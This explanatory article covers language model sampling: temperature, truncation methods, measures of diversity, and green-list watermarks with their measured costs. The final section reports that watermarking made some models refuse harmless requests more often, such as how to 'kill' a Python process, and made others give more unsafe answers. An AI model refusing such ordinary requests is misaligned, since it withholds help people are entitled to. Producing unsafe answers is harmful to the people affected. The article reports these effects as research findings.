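# How constraints on language model sampling affect the diversity and quality of text

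## How a language model picks words, and what diversity of output means

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and a separate procedure draws one token according to those probabilities. Developers alter this process by shifting probability toward the likeliest tokens to keep the text coherent. They also leave statistical patterns, called watermarks, in the word choices so that they can later recognize the text as machine-made, and they train models toward answers that people rate highly. Critics say all of these practices make AI text narrower or worse. This claim is hard to judge because "narrower" can mean several things, and text can become narrower in one sense but not in another.

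### From scores to words

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe what happens at a single step. The model works with a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

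p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. The probabilities sum to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. Sampling means drawing one token from this distribution. The token is appended to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and this repeats until the answer ends.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost certainly not be "sugary". Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only options, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. (Logits of 1.39 and 0 would produce these odds, since exp(1.39) is about 4 and exp(0) is 1.) To draw a word, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1, then writes "overcast" if it is below 0.8 and "grey" otherwise.

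That number is usually pseudorandom, meaning that it looks random but a deterministic procedure computes it from a starting value, the seed. Raschka, an author of textbooks on building language models, illustrates this in the lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* with nearly the same sentence, which always continues with "overcast" under one seed and "gray" under another. Across many seeds the draws still match the model's probabilities, but any one seed gives the same result every time if the model, the prompt and the computing environment also stay the same.

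Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p. For the weather sentence, with its 80/20 split between two words, this gives 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of options. Here it is about 1.65, compared with 2 for an even split and 1 if one word were certain.

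Each word choice multiplies the number of possible versions of a passage. Raschka extends the weather sentence into a short paragraph with seven two-way choices (such as "light" or "gentle", and "cup" or "mug"), which allows 2⁷ = 128 versions. If each choice were an independent 80/20 split, the effective number of versions would be 1.65⁷, or about 33.

Low entropy is often appropriate. When Raschka drew 10,000 continuations of "The capital of Germany is" from an example distribution, 9,997 were "Berlin" and the other three were nonsense. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that sameness is a problem for some tasks and desirable for others, so a fall in variety doesn't by itself show that the output is worse.

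### Changing the odds, the draw or the model

Some interventions change word probabilities at sampling time without changing the model. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) writes the model's distribution as p and the distribution the sampler draws from as q(p), where q is any rule that turns one distribution into another. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution, is one such rule, and a watermark that makes certain words more likely is another. If a rule changed the probabilities of two options from 80/20 to 90/10, the effective number of options would drop from 1.65 to 1.38.

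A sampler can also keep the 80/20 odds and replace only the source of randomness. Anthropic describes the watermark in its Claude models as this kind of change, and compares it to a board game whose players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as before, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can check them afterward.

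The remaining option is to change the model itself. Preference tuning is additional training that shifts a model toward answers that people, or a reward model that predicts their ratings, score higher. It changes the logits, so a tuned model might give "overcast" a probability of 97% before any sampling rule applies.

A reader who notices that a chatbot always writes "overcast" cannot tell from the text whether the cause is a sharpened distribution, a repeated seed or a tuned model, and each cause has a different remedy.

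### Four places where variety can disappear

*Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that diversity is a property of a set, not of a single object. Any claim that AI text has become less diverse must therefore be about a particular set. That set could be the words and sentences within one text, the answers one model gives to the same prompt over repeated tries (inter-response diversity), the answers different models give to that prompt, or the texts and ideas of all the people who use these models.

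One of these kinds of diversity can shrink while another does not. Suppose a company used the same random seed for every user of its chatbot. Each answer would have as varied a vocabulary as before, and the chance of "grey" would still be 20% before the seed was chosen. But ten people who typed the same prompt would all get the same answer.

Differences between models can hide the same kind of repetition. If model A always writes "overcast" and model B always writes "grey", each has an effective number of 1, but a pool with equal numbers of answers from both has an effective number of 2. The pool would look the same if each model wrote each word half the time, but each model alone would then have an effective number of 2.

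Something like the A-and-B case shows up in real models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition within a model separately from similarity between models and reported a great deal of both. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked both over time in five families of openly downloadable models, using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The study sampled at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts and compared them on 25 measures of content and form. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. For example, on the measure of how common the vocabulary is, the average distance fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within a model and rose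 from 0.138 to 0.183 between models. The models' sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend has no single identified cause.

A group's ideas can become less diverse even as each member produces more of them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike, apparently because the model proposed similar ideas to different users. For example, if ten people each have three ideas of their own and all switch to the same five, each person gains two ideas, but the group goes from as many as thirty different ideas to five.

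### How researchers measure diversity

The oldest measures of diversity are based on wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, the three answers "the sky is grey", "the sky is grey" and "the sky is overcast" contain twelve words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/12, or 0.42. They contain nine two-word runs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 4/9, or 0.44.

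Length distorts this ratio, because a longer text has to reuse words like "the" and "is". *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) therefore compares texts only at fixed sizes, and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) includes a version that adjusts for length and vocabulary. Removing duplicate answers before scoring, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does, also changes the result. Doing this to the three weather answers would raise distinct-1 from 0.42 to 0.63 and remove the repetition that a study of inter-response diversity is meant to measure.

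Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a score for how much of one text's wording also occurs in another. It scores every answer against the rest of the set and averages the results, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity. (Some papers report 1 minus self-BLEU, which reverses the direction.) The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites reports that the measure can fail to detect mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few typical answers, in an older type of text generator. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting self-BLEU together with the repetition of long n-grams and the compression ratio, which reflects how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. This is sensible advice for measuring diversity of wording, which is all that these three measures cover.

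*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) shows how much counting distinct n-grams leaves out. In one experiment, crowdworkers wrote five answers with different content to a prompt, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one rephrased set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which give the same message in different words. On a task where workers completed three-word prompts, distinct n-grams had a correlation of only 0.33 with the real difference in content, compared with 0.68 for the best automatic measure and 0.78 for human raters. On the same task, their correlation with the temperature setting was 0.91. A rise in distinct n-grams at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence of new content.

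Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning more closely. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that related texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Answers to the same prompt are related by default, so two of them can score 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed model answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72.

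Human ratings confirm that embedding similarity is a rough measure. Qiu and colleagues had annotators judge 90 pairs of answers, and the similarity of whole-answer embeddings correlated at 0.417 with their ratings of shared meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, gave 0.606. With ratings of shared form (layout, length, manner of writing), the correlation was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% when the same answers were matched sentence by sentence.

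A more direct approach is to count distinct meanings. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) draws ten answers to a prompt and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group unless a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. A trained classifier sorts the answers. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, so it may wrongly split or merge a fair number of groups. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, though both models are now old.

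A plain count also leaves out how common each meaning is. Nine "overcast" and one "grey" count as two, and so do five of each. The effective number of options accounts for how common each one is, but it still depends on what one counts. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. The labels covered 37 different comparisons, with an effective number of 6.23. But many answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, there were 11 different comparisons, 85.1% of the answers compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86.

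### Why diversity needs a quality bar

Nonsense can score well to some degree on every measure described so far. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel tracked the language model OLMo through its training. Its lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the start, when it had learned nothing and produced random tokens, and dropped sharply by the first checkpoint.

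The usual fix is to count only answers that pass some test of quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, did this with computer programs, which can be tested strictly. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all the inputs. Effective semantic diversity is the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32. On an embedding measure alone, the untuned Llama 3.1 model looked the most diverse of the three versions compared, although very few of its programs ran.

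Prose has no such test, so researchers need a judge. Zhang and colleagues use a reward model that scores each answer from 1 to 10, and they combine quality with novelty by imagining a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p = 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing, and later answers weigh less because the user may have left:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) u_i

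The sum runs over those of the k answers that are new, and u_i is the quality of answer i. For ten answers the factor in front is 0.224. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and one that gave ten different perfect answers would score 10. Preference tuning pushes models toward answers that reward models score highly, so the scale is somewhat circular and may favor tuned models. Still, the measure gives low scores to answers that are varied but poor. Of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the very small Llama 3.2-1B was the most varied. It averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten and a utility of 2.81, not much above the score for repeating one perfect answer.

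## Low temperature and truncated sampling

Temperature is the best-known way to change the odds of words without changing the model. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before it applies softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the same as raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

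At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the weather sentence's 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing both by their total, 0.68, gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06, and the effective number of options falls from 1.65 to 1.25. At T = 2 the probabilities are about 0.67 and 0.33, and the effective number rises to 1.89. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1. Always choosing that word is called greedy decoding.

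Small changes in word probabilities add up over a passage. The weather paragraph with seven 80/20 choices has about 33 effective versions at T = 1 but only about 5 at T = 0.5. The version that uses the likelier word all seven times makes up 21% of draws at T = 1 and 65% at T = 0.5.

### Cutting off unlikely words

Temperature changes the probability of every token but removes none. Truncation methods give some tokens a probability of zero and rescale the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as likely as the top one.

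Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p and illustrated it with two unfinished sentences. After "The battle that ensued", a model gave "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2%, "left" 4.5% and "would" 3.2%. In a definition of a rainbow that broke off at "dispersion of", it gave "light" 98.3%, "sunlight" 1.3% and "water" 0.1%. At T = 1, the rules would keep these words:

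| Rule | The battle that ensued … | … dispersion of … |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | was | light |
| Top-k, k = 3 | was, lasted, between | light, sunlight, water |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | was, lasted, between, left | light |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | was, lasted | light |

Top-k's weakness is that it always keeps the same number of candidates. In this example it drops "left", a good continuation, and keeps "water", which would make the definition wrong. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p so that the number of candidates would fall as the model's confidence rises.

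When a sampler uses both temperature and truncation, their order matters. At T = 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4%, and a top-p cutoff of 0.9 applied afterward keeps "water", "moisture" and "a" as well. If the cutoff is applied first, only "light" remains, and raising the temperature cannot restore the other tokens. When temperature is applied first, min-p keeps fewer unlikely tokens than top-p. With a min-p fraction of 0.1, the cutoff at T = 3 is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, at 80.9% and 19.1%.

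Truncation is useful because tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary don't fit at any given point. Each is very unlikely, but if they had a combined probability of 1% at every step, 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one of them, and the model would then have to continue from the mistake. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. However, this may discard some legitimate tokens too. The paper also shows how to prove that certain tokens are legitimate without using a threshold.

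### Why the likeliest text is often not the best

One way to avoid the risk of unlikely words is to search for the most probable text. Greedy decoding does this crudely, while beam search does it more thoroughly by keeping several partial texts at each step and extending those with the highest total probability.

Holtzman and colleagues tested greedy decoding and beam search on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, very small by current standards. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens that continued the openings of web pages, and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.66% of passages with greedy decoding and 28.94% with beam search, compared with 0.36% for top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and 0.28% for human text. One beam-search continuation of a story about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university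 until the passage ended. The model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, which made further repetition more likely.

Even without loops, the most likely text is a strange target because it looks very different from almost everything the model would write. Suppose a text consists of 100 independent choices between two words, one with a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The most likely text uses the likelier word every time. It is more probable than any other single text, but its probability is only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. A typical sample contains around 20 of the less likely words.

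Human text is less predictable than greedy text but more predictable than text sampled without truncation. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise (−ln p) per token, can be read as the effective number of options at each step. By GPT-2's own probabilities, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, compared with 1.50 for greedy text and 22.73 for text sampled without truncation. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came close to the human figure, with 13.13. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the gap between human and greedy text is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious.

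### Where a low temperature helps

The objections to high-probability text apply mainly to open-ended writing. In translation and summarization, the input determines most of what the output should contain, so Holtzman and colleagues consider repetition and blandness less of a problem there. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) also treats the most probable sequence as a sensible goal for question answering. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) reports that sampling methods failed to produce high-quality text in such directed tasks.

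Raising the temperature also reduced accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Nguyen and colleagues gave grade-school word problems to Mistral 7B, a small open model, and sampled without truncation. It solved 29.56% of them at a temperature of 0.7, 17.51% at 1.0 and none at 1.5. The accuracy of the much larger Mistral Large on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.72% at 0.5 to 31.25% at 1.0 and 2.90% at 3.0.

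Lowering the temperature can make a long solution much more likely to be correct. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at T = 1 the right token at each step has a probability of 95% and a single wrong one has 5%. The chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At T = 0.5, the right token's probability rises to 99.7% at each step, and the chance of a flawless solution rises to 95%. This works only because the right token was already the most likely one at every step, and a lower temperature makes an error more likely wherever the most likely token is wrong.

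### One try and many tries

Variety between attempts is useful in itself for methods that sample many answers and keep one. For example, a programmer can run ten candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests.

Suppose a model faces ten problems and has two possible approaches to each, one right and one wrong. On seven problems it takes the right approach 80% of the time, and on the other three only 20% of the time. A reliable checker recognizes a correct answer whenever one turns up. The expected number of problems solved is then:

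| Temperature | One try each | Ten tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Near 0 (greedy) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Greedy decoding is the best of these settings for a single try but the worst for ten, because the model repeats the same three mistakes on every try. The whole difference comes from the hard problems. At T = 1, the model finds the right approach to a hard problem at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. At T = 0.5, the right approach has only a 6% chance on each try, and this figure falls to 45%.

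When no checker is available, a common substitute is to take a vote among the attempts and choose the most common answer. A low temperature can spoil this vote as well. Suppose a model can begin a solution in four ways. Three have a probability of 20% each and lead to the right answer, and the fourth has a probability of 40% and leads to a wrong one. At T = 1, the right answer gets 60% of the votes on average and usually wins. At T = 0.5, its share falls to 43%, and over many attempts the wrong answer usually wins. Greedy decoding always produces the wrong answer because it always chooses the fourth beginning.

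Nguyen and colleagues tested majority voting on the word problems with 20 combinations of settings each for min-p and top-p. They plotted accuracy against the variety of the correct solutions, and min-p gave better trade-offs between the two. But more randomness helps only up to a point, because if the temperature is so high that a model solves nothing, sampling ten answers doesn't help.

### Temperature and creativity

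People often describe temperature as a language model's creativity setting. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2-Chat 70B and the prompt "Write a story." They generated stories at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2 and selected 31 of them. Thirty-six people each rated five of the selected stories on five-point scales, judging novelty and typicality by comparison with the story produced by greedy decoding.

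Each one-unit increase in temperature was associated with stories that were about 0.31 points more novel and 0.24 points harder to follow. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences held together. The drawback of a low temperature for this tuned model was that its answers were too similar. At the lowest setting, it could produce only one story besides the greedy one. It did not break down as GPT-2 did, and its stories tended to be easier to follow at lower temperatures.

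Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their embeddings with that of the greedy story. The ranges of distances overlapped heavily across temperatures. Higher temperatures produced unusual stories sooner, but those stories were not much further from the greedy one than the stories at lower temperatures. The study is small, with one prompt and moderate agreement between raters. It also kept top-k at 50 throughout, which excluded many words that the model could otherwise have produced at a temperature of 2.

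Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had several models of around 7 billion parameters write one continuation for each of many story prompts. As the temperature rose, vocabulary became more varied, with only a small loss of relevance to the prompt, but variety of meaning showed no consistent trend. The vocabulary result fits the strong link that Tevet and Berant found between temperature and distinct n-grams. Because each model wrote only one continuation per prompt, the study didn't measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt would differ.

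"Turning Up the Heat", the paper that introduced min-p, claimed that the method avoids the trade-off between quality and diversity, producing more varied text that stays coherent at high temperatures. In the paper's main human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. At T = 1, in the settings meant to give high diversity, min-p scored 8.02 for quality and 7.74 for diversity, compared with 7.67 and 7.04 for top-p.

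Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and came to a different conclusion. The original analysis had left out the ratings for plain sampling without truncation, a third of all the scores. Plain sampling had scored 7.96 and 7.66 at T = 1, almost the same as min-p. They made 12 comparisons of min-p with the other two samplers across the three temperatures. Five favored min-p at the usual threshold for significance, but after a correction for the number of tests, only the comparison with plain sampling on quality at T = 3 did.

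The inventors of min-p then ran a second human study with a new design. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted its results as showing that min-p outperformed other samplers only in settings that scored worse than other available settings. They also ran the grade-school mathematics test on nine models at 31 temperatures. When every sampler received the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the rest.

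The critique is convincing on the main claim, but it doesn't show that min-p is useless. At T = 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.42% of the word problems with min-p and 0.68% with top-p. But it solved 35.18% with min-p at T = 0.7, so a user who wants correct answers has little reason to raise the temperature to 1.5.

At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.1, which usually leaves only one or a few words to choose from, was rated 2.40 for diversity, compared with 7.66 for plain sampling. Raising the temperature of plain sampling to 3 left diversity at 7.43 and lowered quality from 7.96 to 6.83. Each figure is based on a single set of three stories, so small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that sampling settings can reduce diversity far more easily than they can increase it.

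### What a higher temperature cannot restore

Preference tuning also sharpens the odds. A higher temperature can undo this for a single choice between two words. If tuning turned the 80/20 weather odds into 97/3, a temperature of about 2.5 would restore the original odds.

But the sampler normally applies one temperature to every token, while tuning changes some choices more than others. A temperature high enough to restore the options that tuning suppressed would also make bad words more likely in places where one word was rightly near certain before tuning. In the rainbow definition, for example, "light" loses almost two thirds of its probability at T = 3 to words that mostly don't belong there. Truncation can then remove the bad words, but it also removes good words that tuning has made very unlikely.

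Temperature also never changes the ranking of the options. If "grey" was more likely than "overcast" before tuning but less likely after it, no temperature can reverse that change. Raising the temperature only brings their probabilities closer together.

### Which commercial models still offer the setting

Many developers can no longer adjust the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic removed these settings starting with Claude Opus 4.7.

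OpenAI's rules are less uniform. According to an error message posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". In the newer GPT-6 family, OpenAI offers that effort level for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5.2 rule still applies, only the first two would accept a temperature. According to the documentation for its Kimi models, the Chinese lab Moonshot had also fixed temperature and top-p for its thinking model by May 2026.

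People who run open models on their own hardware can still choose any sampler, and the common software for running them includes min-p. The experiments described here all used open models released no later than 2024. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, because they cannot vary its temperature.

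## Watermarks that favor some words over others

Temperature and truncation change a token's probability based on how likely it already is, while a watermark can change it based on a secret list. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced the best-known scheme of this kind. At each step, the scheme makes a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, more likely. A detector with the secret key used to generate these lists checks whether a text contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

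### How a green list works

The sampler begins each step by feeding the previous token and the key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary, which puts a fraction γ of the tokens on a green list and the rest on a red list. The split therefore changes when the previous token changes.

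In the simplest version, the sampler never writes a red token. Sixteen green tokens in a row are then enough to detect the watermark, but the rule also bans necessary words. For example, it would often forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

The softer version, which later studies mostly tested, adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before softmax. This multiplies the probability of each green token by e^δ and rescales the whole distribution:

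q_i = p_i e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G) for a green token

q_i = p_i / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G) for a red token

Here p_i is the model's own probability for token i, q_i is the token's probability after watermarking, and G is the total probability the model gave green tokens. At δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. A red word with a probability of 99.9% would still have at least 99.3% after watermarking, so the model would nearly always choose "Obama".

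The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens g among the T tokens of the text, and compares the count with what a writer who didn't know the key would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens and should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 ordinary texts. In their tests on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with δ = 2, the watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector flagged 98.4% of them.

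Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this choice with spike entropy, S = Σ p_k / (1 + m p_k), where m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. They prove that the expected share of green tokens is at least γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) times the average S. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this lower bound is 50% when every token is certain, the same share expected by chance, and close to 88% when every step offers many equally likely tokens. The test passages had an average S of 0.807, which gives an expected count of at least about 142 green tokens out of 200.

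### Why the bias does not average out

In the weather sentence, "overcast" has a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. Suppose exactly one of them is green, with an equal chance for each, and the boost is 2. "Overcast" rises to 97% if it is green and falls to 35% if "grey" is green. Its probability averages 66% over many keys, well below the original 80%.

The two cases don't cancel because "overcast" has only 20 percentage points to gain but 80 to lose. They would cancel if the words had started out equal, since a word with a probability of 50% goes to 88% or 12%. With unequal words, the less likely one gains on average, and it gains more as the boost grows:

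| Boost δ | "Overcast" if it is green | "Overcast" if "grey" is green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 71% | 79% |
| 1 | 92% | 60% | 76% |
| 2 | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 7% | 53% |

In a real vocabulary, both words can also land on the same list, which leaves their relative odds unchanged. With half the vocabulary green, this happens about half the time, so a boost of 2 would bring the average to 73% instead of 66%. The scheme is still a biased watermark, meaning that it changes token probabilities even after averaging over keys.

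In the 66% case, the average effect on this choice is about the same as raising the temperature to 2, and the effective number of options rises from 1.65 to 1.90. Across many keys, a green list makes word choice more varied but risks making unlikely words appear too often. Under a single key, the effect doesn't average out, because the same word gets the boost every time the same token comes before it.

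Small shifts can matter even where the model is nearly certain. Suppose a program has 100 places where the right token has a probability of 99.9% and one wrong token has the other 0.1%. The chance of getting all 100 right is 90%. If green tokens get a boost of 2, and only the wrong token is green in half of those places and only the right token is green in the other half, the chance falls to 69%.

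### What it cost in experiments

A watermark that favors some words by a fixed amount does the most damage when the whole answer is a single word. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) showed this in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* with LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B. They compared watermarks at a "moderate" strength, where the detector catches 75% of watermarked 50-token passages and wrongly flags 1% of other texts. They rescaled each performance score so that 1 meant as good as the unwatermarked model and 0 meant no better than random guessing.

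On classification tasks, such as answering yes or no, the original green-list scheme lowered scores by 10 to 20% on average. Prompts for such a task often end with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:", so a key that makes "yes" green and "no" red for one question does so for every question in the test. For OPT on one set of yes-or-no questions, a random key had a 19% chance of reducing accuracy to that of guessing. A company that uses a single key could therefore see a much larger drop than the average over keys.

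The losses were smaller where the answer didn't depend on one token. Scores on multiple-choice questions usually fell by 5 to 10%. The options were phrases averaging 17 or 34 words, and long phrases all contain roughly the same share of green tokens, so the watermark seldom changed their ranking. Translation scores also fell by about 5 to 10%. Scores for short answers to reading questions fell by up to 10% on one test and 15% on another. The model generated these answers with greedy decoding, so the watermark changed the output only when the boost lifted a green token above the model's first choice.

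Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported much larger losses in *WaterBench*. They tested Llama2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B on nine tasks, with each watermark strong enough for the detector to catch about 95% of answers. The soft green list cut Llama 2's overall score by 62.3% and InternLM's by 72.2%. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 54.7% of these comparisons without a watermark and 0.6% with the green list.

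So steep a drop probably reflects the settings more than green lists in general. Some of the tasks require answers of one to three words, and a detector can recognize text that short only if the boost is very large. The same boost also applied to the long answers, which a detector could have recognized with a much smaller one. Ajith and colleagues object that WaterBench picked an arbitrary combination of γ and δ that reached the target strength. They instead chose the combination that raised perplexity the least.

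Watermark strength also affected how an AI judge rated the text. Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, had Llama-2-7B continue 1,003 passages with and without a green list, using γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the unwatermarked version 67.4% of the time and the watermarked one 25.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. It marked the watermarked text down mainly for coherence, depth and use of examples, but rated accuracy as equal in more than half of the pairs. At δ = 2 the detector still worked, but the judge had much more trouble telling the versions apart.

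### Truthfulness, safety and refusals

Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and whether it refuses can depend on the first few words of the answer. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) examined how watermarks affect refusals in seven tuned models with up to 27 billion parameters. It tested the green-list scheme and a watermark based on Gumbel-max sampling, which uses the key only to make the draw.

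Truthfulness fell in all the models, and it fell more under the green list. The effect on safety varied by model. Under the green list, Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused more requests of every kind. Its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process, rose by 14.2%. Qwen2-7B refused 7.0% fewer harmless requests and gave 1.2% more unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also became less safe, though they refused harmless requests about as often as before. The green list affected safety less in larger versions of Qwen2.5, but their truthfulness still fell.

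Verma and colleagues attribute the variation to the random lists. The words that begin a refusal can be red while those that begin a harmful answer are green, and the words that matter differ between models. The problem that Ajith and colleagues found with "Answer:" may also contribute. Chatbot answers all begin after the same formatting tokens, so if the hash covers only a few tokens, a given key produces the same lists for the first word of every answer. In that case, a different key might have made Phi-3-Mini less cautious instead of more.

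It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from favoring green words. Under the Gumbel-max watermark, which keeps the odds of any single answer unchanged when averaged over keys, Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 43.5%, three times as much as under the green list. Similarly, Singh and Zou's judge preferred unwatermarked text to text with a watermark that was also meant to keep the odds unchanged, by 67.5% to 25.3%, almost the same margin as for the green list. They used one key for the whole test, and a guarantee about the average over keys doesn't cover a single key. These comparisons measure the effects of particular watermarks under particular keys.

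To recover the truthfulness and safety lost to watermarking, Verma and colleagues propose generating several watermarked answers and using a reward model to pick the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain grows in proportion to √(ln n) for n answers, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Choosing from two answers recovered most of the loss, and choosing from four matched or beat a single unwatermarked answer. The watermark remained about as easy to detect. For Llama 8B, the detector missed 6.5% of watermarked texts with a single answer and 6.4% with the better of two.

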